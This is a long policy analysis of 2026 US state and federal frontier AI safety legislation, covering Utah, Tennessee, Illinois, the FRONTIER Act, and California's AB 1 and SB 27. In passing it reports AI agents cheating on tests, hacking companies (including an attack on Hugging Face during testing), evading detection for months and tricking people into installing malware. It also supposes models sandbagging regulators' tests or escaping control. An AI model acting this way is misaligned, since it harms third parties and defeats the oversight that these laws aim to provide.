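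An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) pointed out that the first state to meet serious resistance from the administration was reliably Republican, which undercut the claim that federal action was aimed at bad policies in Democratic states. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Many factors affect primaries, so this does not prove that AI safety wins Republican votes, but defying the White House on the subject evidently did not stop him from winning.

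Supporters of an AI safety bill in Tennessee weakened it to accommodate the White House, but it still did not pass. Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, told a state advisory council that the administration had reviewed the bill and that the text incorporated its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*. The Tennessee House passed the bill 94 to 0 on 16 April (LegiScan, *TN HB1898*, 2026). But the Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists that version as dead on 24 April.

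Nebraska's bill, from Senator Tanya Storer, would have required plans for catastrophic risks and risks to children. It left committee by 7 votes to 0, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026), but the legislature postponed it indefinitely on 17 April. In Michigan, where the parties share power, the Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced a bill in June 2025 that would require outside auditors. It had bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025), but in March 2026 it was still moving between committees.

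The Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska bills all combined provisions on catastrophic risk with provisions on child safety. This had a practical advantage, because the Trump administration had exempted some child protection laws from its campaign against state AI rules. It also let Fiefia open the floor debate with the story of a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. The danger for safety organisations is that legislators may keep the popular child safety provisions and weaken those on catastrophic risk. In Tennessee, amendments strengthened protections for minors but narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk.

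The votes suggest that many Republican legislators do not see frontier safety as a Californian cause. But a Republican White House has more influence over them than over Democrats, so it can most easily stop laws in Republican-led states, which would do the most to change the politics in Washington. After the bill stalled in Utah, the House Speaker said that he understood the administration's concerns. In Illinois, by contrast, Edly-Allen dismissed a threat from Trump, as Fortune (2026) reported.

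### Legislators who work together

The sponsors of the three enacted laws now act as a group. In a joint statement in September 2026, Bores and four colleagues urged companies not to wait for legislation and asked the laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The legislators cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They thought that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Their request went well beyond their own laws, none of which requires pacing. The statement is good evidence that the sponsors were coordinating in 2026, but not that they planned the three laws together.

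Lawmakers also cooperate across party lines. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative from Vermont, lead a national task force of state lawmakers on AI policy. In June 2026, Fiefia was one of 203 lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against a proposed three-year federal freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. An effort confined to Sacramento could not have assembled that coalition, which gives state laws some political, but no legal, protection against Congress.

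State agencies could cooperate too. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026), Keshav Narayan proposed that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports with other states. Sharing the reports would help states that lack a frontier AI law or the staff to enforce one.

### Why OpenAI supports aligned state laws

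OpenAI had opposed earlier state efforts but endorsed the Illinois bill. According to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that represents startups, OpenAI described the approach as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

A company has commercial reasons to want states to pass aligned laws. Latham & Watkins expect that compliance programmes built for California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois, at least until the audits begin. Aligned laws also give Congress a ready-made text, which benefits a company that can accept SB 53 by making an unfamiliar and more demanding federal law less likely. Once several states share a standard, lobbyists can portray any state that proposes stricter rules as breaking the consensus.

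Such support makes it easier for safety organisations to get laws about as strict as SB 53 passed, and the Illinois audit shows that slightly stricter laws are possible. But the support does not mean that OpenAI would accept a common standard that required companies to delay a release or slow down training.

### Do many states make a patchwork?

Industry groups often complain that state laws leave companies with a patchwork of conflicting rules. Lawyers disagree about whether the frontier laws fit that description. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois act adds to "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard.

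The second description is more accurate for now. A company can meet every incident deadline by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 when the danger is imminent, and no state prohibits anything that another requires. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws also let developers meet some state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. The differences could therefore shrink further if Congress or a federal agency adopted one.

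The patchwork complaint extends beyond frontier laws. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) notes that the Trump administration cites both Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act and the RAISE Act in defence of its plan to override state rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a different criticism in *AI Policy Contagion*, that misguided mandates are spreading from state to state. Harmonisation would not answer this criticism, since it would only spread a bad rule more efficiently. The patchwork objection would also become more serious if states moved from disclosure rules to substantive requirements, such as different tests that a model must pass before release.

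If companies follow the strictest state's law everywhere, however, one demanding law is enough to set the national standard. Other states' laws then serve mainly as backups, which weakens the case for dividing a small staff among several states from the start.

### Can a small staff work in many capitals?

Doris testified for the Nebraska bill in February 2026 and was in Tennessee that April, so a small organisation with a model text can evidently reach several legislatures in one season. The organisation won strong votes in both states but did not get a law passed in either.

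Spreading advocates across states makes sense when the goal is to pass a bill in at least one of them. If 15 people would give a bill an even chance in any one of three states, and each doubling of advocates adds five percentage points, as assumed earlier, then a team of five in each state would have about a 42 per cent chance. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one state passes the bill rises to about 81 per cent, but the chance that all three do is only about 7 per cent.

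Dividing the staff therefore makes sense if any of the three laws would change what the companies do, but not if the law has to be Californian. The calculation also overstates what small teams can do. Below some minimum size, a campaign has nobody to fix the bill after a hostile amendment or answer the companies' lobbyists in the last week of a session. White House opposition could defeat bills in several Republican-led states at once, so their outcomes are not independent.

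Advocates can expand most easily into a state where a committed legislator already has a finished bill. Utah is the obvious candidate, since Fiefia will sit in its Senate in 2027. One extra person could do more there than in a state where advocates still have to find a sponsor, if Utah's Republican leaders are willing to resist a second memo.

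## The case for federal law first

Some of the powers that matter most for frontier AI belong only to the federal government, which has classified intelligence, controls exports, can bind a developer anywhere in the country, and can negotiate treaties. One group wants federal law first because of these powers. Another wants it because they object to California's voters setting rules for the nation. The two groups often back the same bills but want different things from them.

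### What only Washington can do

Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires comparing its answers with classified information that most state officials aren't allowed to see. Federal agencies can make that comparison. By June 2026, the Commerce Department's testing office, then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS. Under SB 53, California receives only summaries of the companies' own risk assessments.

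The federal government's advantage over the states is largest in international matters. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, much of the safety benefit could be lost, and the Constitution bars states from making treaties to address that. Anyone who thinks only an international agreement can prevent a catastrophe has to win federal support eventually.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is a leading advocate of a federal safety law. Her office wrote that standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted a uniform law "so that Congress acts before this technology outruns us", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to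 Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Steinhauser's condition matters because a government might not use its powers for safety. The White House controls exports and intelligence, but it also sent Utah the memo opposing HB 286.

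### Should one state govern the nation?

Many critics of state regulation would be content with a light federal law, including Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, who objected to California regulating how AI is developed. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued that a patchwork of state laws would make it "harder for American companies to innovate and compete", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, rejects the common defence that states are running useful experiments. It describes laws such as SB 53 as "permanent interventions" because they lack the hypothesis, way to measure results and end date that a real experiment would have.

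These complaints rest on an argument about democracy. A company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about training changes the product for every American. Fewer than one in eight Americans live in California, and the rest would live under a rule made by legislators they cannot vote out.

It is reasonable to object that California would be making rules for people in other states, who cannot vote for its legislators, but the objection is weaker than its supporters suggest. Without a rule, the executives of a few companies make the same decisions for the whole country, and nobody elected them either. People in other states also have a remedy, since Congress can override California law. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a state rule can survive for years because Congress cannot agree on a replacement.

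The objection is also much stronger against some laws than others. SB 53 gives Ohioans information about AI risks and takes almost nothing from them. A limit on how fast capabilities advance, such as SB 27, could delay new medicines for Ohioans as well as protect them from a catastrophe. It would be better for a national legislature to make that choice, if it were willing to make it in time.

Most safety advocates would be satisfied with a strong federal floor but not a weak federal ceiling, and the reverse is true of critics who want a single rulebook. In June 2026 two members of Congress tried to write a bill that would satisfy both groups.

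### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. They wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that someone would govern AI, and the question was whether Congress would build a clear national framework. They also argued that AI's risks cross state lines, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes.

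Much of the draft copies the state laws, including SB 53's revenue threshold, safety frameworks and deadlines for reporting incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies several differences. Developers would have to report more incidents that had not yet hurt anyone, but would not have to report a model deceiving them, which SB 53 covers. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

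The audits would go further than any state's. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, each large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by CAISI. The organisation would check whether the company had followed its framework, as Illinois auditors will from 2028. It would also judge whether the framework was good enough to control catastrophic risk, which would close the largest gap in SB 53.

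According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Victims could not sue an auditor for losses caused by a model it had audited. This immunity might draw more firms into a field with few qualified auditors, but it would also give auditors less reason to be careful.

In return, states could not make or enforce any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. The ban would end three years after enactment. States would keep their general laws, common-law remedies such as negligence claims, and rules on how people use or deploy AI. State attorneys general could seek injunctions under the federal law and choose to receive the audit reports.

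Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, though Roll Call points out that the text does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. The draft would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Its effect on other laws is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that a rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, while one that forced them to retrain the model might not. A state limit on the pace of AI development would very clearly regulate development, so the draft would have blocked a law like SB 27 for three years.

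### How safety groups, unions and Democrats responded

Safety groups opposed the draft even though its audits were stronger than any they had won in a state. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. His group was already running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it did too little to justify overriding the states.

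Union leaders were blunter. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants answered "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry, according to AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. More than 130 organisations then signed Demand Progress' letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They accepted that some provisions were worthwhile but pointed out that Congress could pass those "on their own merits, whenever it likes". Signatories to a separate letter on the Economic Policy Institute's website, including the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asked for a federal law that would be "a floor, not a ceiling".

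Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, three Democrats who chair their party's House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, declined to support the draft. They wrote in the commission's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Legis1 reports that Lieu later complained that the draft left out many issues.

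These objections would be hard to meet with one amendment. Steinhauser might accept preemption in exchange for more, Lieu wanted a broader bill, and the signatories who asked for a floor did not want to give up state authority at all. Industry groups also had complaints. Still, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

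### What would justify giving up state authority?

The draft compares well with the laws that states have already passed, but a fair comparison also has to include the laws that a three-year ban would stop them from passing.

Suppose that existing state laws remove 2 per cent of catastrophic risk and that, without the ban, California would have a 30 per cent chance of replacing them with a law that removes 10 per cent, the figure in the worked example above. State authority is then worth an expected 4.4 per cent reduction in risk (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10). If there is only an even chance that federal officials will enforce a federal law seriously, that law would have to remove 8.8 per cent when enforced just to match what the states gave up. These inputs are all guesses, but they show why a federal law that copied SB 53 word for word would still be a bad trade.

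To be worth the trade-off, a federal duty would probably have to let outsiders judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, and let someone stop the model if they are not. Its enforcement also should not depend entirely on one administration. The June draft let outsiders judge the precautions and partly met the enforcement condition through the state attorneys general, but it gave no official a specific power to suspend a dangerous model.

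The sponsors added that power in July, when they turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the two, based on summaries from the sponsors' offices, including the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
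|---|---|---|
| Outsiders judge whether precautions are adequate | For developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | For developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outsiders check compliance with the framework | Every six months, for the same developers | Every year, for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
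| Power to suspend a model | None | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent; up to 45 days at first, then renewable orders of 90 days |
| State rules displaced | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Those on developers' catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports |
| End of preemption | Three years after enactment | None |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test partly addresses the complaint that SB 53 exempts companies with little revenue but powerful models. The act's standard for adequate precautions is more troubling, because it is met if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with enormous expected benefits could therefore pass despite a chance of disaster that most people would refuse to accept.

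The July bill would preempt fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but it would preempt them permanently. Its list of preempted laws does not include limits on how fast a company may develop more capable models, so California could argue that it was still free to pass SB 27. AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, is much more likely to be preempted. The bill should be clearer about SB 53 itself. Trahan's office names it as a target, along with the New York and Illinois laws, but the bill only forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations", and a court might decide that an existing law is not new.

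If the bill did displace SB 53, the preemption clause has no delayed start, but companies would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits. California could therefore lose its rules up to a year before the federal ones replaced them, and on Jurkovic's forecast that could be the most important year.

The June draft made a real concession by ending its preemption of state laws after three years. States could then have enforced their old laws again or passed stricter ones, while the federal duties continued. States would have regained this power even if Congress did nothing, a valuable default given how often Congress fails to act. But companies would surely have lobbied for an extension, and state agencies would have lost staff and experience in the meantime.

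How much the end date helps depends on when dangerous AI arrives. A ban enacted in spring 2027 would last until spring 2030. Ege Erdil's timeline puts full automation around 2040, which would leave states a decade to act after the ban, but Jurkovic's has superintelligence probably arriving during it.

Congress could also get most of the uniformity it wants without preempting state law. All three state frontier laws already accept an equivalent federal standard for some duties, and a company that chooses to follow the federal standard and then breaks it also violates state law, as Morrison Foerster explains. The company would have one set of rules, and a state could still act if federal officials did not. The sponsors' case for preemption would be stronger if they explained why this is not enough.

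### Federal power without a statute

The most forceful federal action on frontier AI in 2026 came from the White House rather than Congress. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then considered requiring a government review before models are released. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". But according to CSIS, the executive order that President Trump signed in early June only set up a voluntary framework, under which companies could give the government access to models before release for a review of up to 30 days.

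On 12 June the administration used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

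The export-control directive was binding, but it was not much of a safety obligation. It restricted who could use two models from one company but set no safety standard for them or for rival models. It would not have prevented an American from misusing Mythos or stopped the model from escaping Anthropic's control. The voluntary framework is meant for examining dangerous capabilities before release, but no company has to take part.

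Together they may still change what companies do. A developer that has seen the government remove a rival's best models has a strong reason to volunteer. But it can only guess what officials want. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November. Officials could use such a system to protect the public or to reward companies they like, and outsiders would struggle to tell which they were doing.

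The episode does help the federal case in one respect. An administration could stop a dangerous model within days, while California would first need a law giving someone the authority. The FRONTIER Act would formalize this improvised power, with written findings, a hearing at which the Commerce Secretary must justify the order, and court review. It would also make that procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would gain protection from arbitrary orders, and the government would lose some freedom to act in an emergency that Congress had not foreseen.

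### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will control them from January 2027. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to the Associated Press count in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. The new majority will run the committees and can compel companies to testify and hand over documents. This could reveal useful information about frontier developers even if no bill passes.

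Trahan has already raised her demands. She once thought the transparency and safety rules in the FRONTIER Act were the most that a Republican Congress would accept, but in Trahan (2026), *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, she called them "table stakes". Her new version would embed independent evaluators with continuing access in the largest AI companies. Developers would have to report near misses, and the government could order specific corrections or pause a model if its developer failed to control catastrophic risk. She also said the bill should address the threat of recursive self-improvement.

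On paper, this comes close to a duty that would justify giving up some state authority. Trahan has praised the state frontier laws as a blueprint and condemned earlier attempts to erase them, but the bill she introduced in July would permanently displace them. Safety organisations should find out whether her new version would do the same before they decide how hard to work for it.

Other Democrats have promised action in broader terms. Greg Casar, the leader of the progressive caucus in Congress, called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Senator Ed Markey joked about the number of subpoenas to come, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). These remarks show that AI will get attention, but they do not commit anyone to a particular federal standard.

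The most optimistic forecast is in Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), written the morning after the election. He expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. It would include mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Early results suggested that Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate.

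Trump's veto is a much higher barrier, and Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that he keeps it. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even with those numbers Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thought that Trump might sign a strong bill, because the defeat could discredit his advisers and the companies were softening their opposition. That is possible, but Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies when the June draft appeared. Newsroom America also reported that the technology journalist Casey Newton was cautious because Congress spent years after 2016 debating social media and never passed meaningful regulation.

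The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had not advanced since, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will expire with the current Congress in January unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

Still, the election weakens the claim that Congress is necessarily too slow. If a new version passed in March 2027 with the same deadlines, the government could issue emergency orders immediately, and the companies' frameworks would be due by March 2028. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, only two months earlier. The difference in speed is therefore small if Hashim is right about Congress, but very large if Newton is right.

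Even after the election, most advocates would reduce risk more in California than in Congress. Suppose the election doubled the effect of each extra advocate in Washington and raised the value left after delay from 0.5 to 0.7. One more advocate there would then remove about 0.023 per cent of the total risk, nearly three times the previous figure but only half of California's 0.047 per cent. But a federal bill now needs Republican votes and a Republican president's signature, so an advocate whom Republican senators or the White House already trust could do far more in Washington than in a legislature that Democrats control.

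## How strong a law can California pass, and how soon?

An extra advocate does more good in Sacramento than in Washington only if California can pass a law much stronger than SB 53 and bring it into force in time. By early December 2026 it had not done so, though lawmakers had just introduced bills that would go much further.

The laws Newsom had signed that September prepare for independent oversight without requiring it. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organisations to review AI models for safety risks, but developers don't have to use them. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors from 2029 and sets standards for their independence and integrity, but doesn't regulate the companies they audit. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, thought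 the year's bills as a whole kept the state at the forefront of American AI regulation, though that assessment is generous on frontier safety.

The two laws do help with the shortage of qualified auditors that Illinois may face in 2028. California is setting up a system for approving assessors before it requires anyone to use them.

### The executive order and the November report

Governor Newsom tried to speed this up with *Executive Order N-9-26* (18 September 2026). It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organisations. The agency must also finish preparing for the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, more than a year ahead of the statute's date. The order binds state agencies but doesn't require anything of companies.

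Its more important instruction was to recommend changes to the law within two months. Newsom asked about four:

- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers
- having outsiders verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover more cases of lost control

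He justified the request with recent incidents, including AI agents "working, in some instances undetected for months, to hack other companies".

The agency's 85-page report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own. Independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, a power Newsom had not asked about in his four questions.

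Four outside experts advised on the report: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, was now promoting a shutdown power and a cap on self-improvement. His shift is strong evidence that a wider range of laws is now politically possible in California, but the recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them.

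### AB 1 would put state-assigned evaluators inside the companies

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on 7 December. It would amend SB 53. The table compares the two, using the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) and Mowshowitz's reading of the bill.

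| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who owes the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Outside oversight | None required | Embedded evaluators, assigned by the state, at large developers |
| Risk assessment | As the company's own framework provides | Required before internal use and before release |
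| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 24 hours; one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Recursive self-improvement | Not named | Treated as a catastrophic risk |
| Emergency powers | None | Office of Emergency Services may issue emergency orders |

The new thresholds would cover more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The computing threshold would fall tenfold, to the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Developers that sell in Europe therefore already need to know which of their models exceed it. The spending test addresses the business groups' complaint about SB 53's revenue test, because a laboratory that has raised billions and sold nothing would now be subject to the full set of duties.

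An annual auditor reviews the records a company has kept, months after the events they describe. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with continuing access to its models and records, could see a dangerous test result the week it arrives, including results from a model the company uses internally and never releases. The state would assign the evaluators, so a company could not choose a lenient one, as it might in Illinois, where developers pick their own auditors.

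Evaluators who work inside a company may lose their independence. American bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, and critics have accused some examiners of growing too close to the people they examine. Evaluators with deep access could also leak or steal a model's weights. The state could rotate its evaluators and restrict sensitive material to the company's premises, but every restriction on access also makes it easier for the company to hide something. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of relying on evaluators.

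AB 1's wider incident rules respond to a 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face's systems during testing. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether that attack, or any other incident of the past year, met SB 53's threshold for a report to the government. Much of what the public knows about these events comes from companies that chose to disclose them. AB 1 would require companies to report such incidents to the government, and the Office of Emergency Services could then order a company to contain an incident or release information about it.

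Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, which he describes as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement", though he expects its authors to fix some technical problems. The penalties need particular attention because amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company that spends $100 million a year on research, the minimum to count as a large developer under AB 1, could pay the lower fine with less than four days' research budget. That fine would not deter it from ignoring an evaluator when a delay would cost more.

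### SB 27 would limit the pace of development

State senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is much more aggressive. Large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research and development, reducing risk, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.

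The bill would also limit the share of computing power that goes into AI research, set a minimum for spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. Mowshowitz adds that it could lead to limits on how fast AI capabilities advance and even absolute limits on capabilities, with the government deciding how these limits change over time. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter.

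The argument for the bill is that no company can safely slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at its launch, said that companies know their products could be catastrophically dangerous but are "not willing to risk falling behind", as White reported. A limit on all the leading laboratories in the state would remove part of that pressure, because a company could run a slow safety test without giving its Californian rivals a lead.

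The cap on research computing is the hardest part to get right. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, thinks AB 1 seems good but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because it caps fractions of computing power. One problem is that a fraction does not limit the total. Under a 30 per cent cap, a company with a million chips could use 300,000 for research, but if it bought another million to serve customers, it could use 600,000. The same rule would be much harsher on a laboratory with few customers, since research takes up most of its computing power. Regulators could lower the percentage as companies grew, but they would have to keep doing so, and companies would fight every reduction.

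Companies would also have some freedom in how they classify their work. An agent that writes software for a customer may run on the same chips as one that helps build the next model, and the customer's conversations may later become training data. The safety minimum has a similar weakness, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Independent verification would help only if evaluators could inspect records of individual computing jobs, not just monthly totals.

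A speed limit on capabilities would avoid these accounting problems, but it needs a reliable measure of capability. Companies would have an incentive to make their models perform worse on regulators' tests, and a model that detected a test might underperform without being instructed to.

The delay on using new models for research is simpler, and evaluators could check compliance from access logs. It would slow the feedback loop that recursive self-improvement depends on. If a laboratory takes four months to build each model with the help of the previous one, a two-month delay would lengthen the cycle to less than six months, because researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime. The delay would also cover models in internal use, which rules about public release do not.

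The reports alone would be valuable because nobody outside the companies now has a reliable monthly record of how much computing power goes into AI research. Without one, the state could not tell whether any pacing rule was working.

### The other bills, and who supports them

SB 11 would go further still by imposing a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a Senate package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Mowshowitz believes SB 13 would build on AB 1. In all, lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the first day of the session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control. Even a failed moratorium bill can help AB 1 by making embedded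 evaluators look like the moderate choice, but it can also divide advocates' time between the two bills.

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Attorney General Rob Bonta are sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the attorney general sponsors only a handful of bills a year. Several researchers at AI companies have welcomed the bills. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both, based on what he has heard of them, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hoped that Google would support them. These are personal views, and their employers' lobbyists may take a different position once the committees start to amend the text.

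Industry groups have so far raised concerns about the cost of compliance and the pace of regulation. Mowshowitz also expects critics to claim that the bills would protect the leading laboratories from competition. He replies that the main restrictions apply only to those laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. He is right about SB 27's caps, but AB 1's fixed costs would burden a company that has just passed $100 million in research spending more than they would burden Google, though a company of that size should still be able to afford them.

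The history of SB 53 suggests that the final bills will be weaker than the first drafts. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine, limited some reportable incidents to those that had already caused harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept assessments of internal models out of public view. AB 1 would now remove the requirement that those incidents had already caused harm. Its supporters may have to concede less this time, because the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents have given them evidence they lacked in 2025. SB 27 could be weakened more, because the legislature could keep the monthly reports and delete everything that slows development.

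### The calendar

The legislature returns for regular business on 4 January 2027. The state constitution bars committees from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the chamber agree to waive the rule. For AB 1 and SB 27, that day is 7 January. Each bill must then pass committees and a floor vote in one chamber, then do the same in the other. With the leadership's help, the first floor votes could come in February or March. On the usual schedule, they would come by early June and the final votes in mid-September, and the governor would have until mid-October to sign.

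An ordinary bill does not take effect sooner if it passes early in the year. A law that the governor signs in March 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, the same day as one signed in October. Supporters who want a law in force during 2027 need a different procedure, and the table gives the main options. The Assembly has 80 members and the Senate has 40.

| Route | Votes needed (Assembly, Senate) | When the law could take effect |
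|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 41, 21 | 1 January 2028 |
| Bill with an urgency clause | 54, 27 | On signature, perhaps in spring 2027 |
| Special session that ends on 26 February | 41, 21 | 28 May 2027 |
| Bill attached to the state budget | 41, 21 | On signature, probably in late June 2027 |

Judging by past votes, a moderate bill could probably pass with an urgency clause. SB 53 received enough votes for one, with 59 in the Assembly and 29 in the Senate. SB 1047 had enough in the Senate but fell six votes short in the Assembly, and a bill as demanding as SB 27 would probably struggle to do better than SB 1047. The state constitution also forbids urgency laws that create an office or change an office's duties. Opponents might invoke this against AB 1, which provides for a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center.

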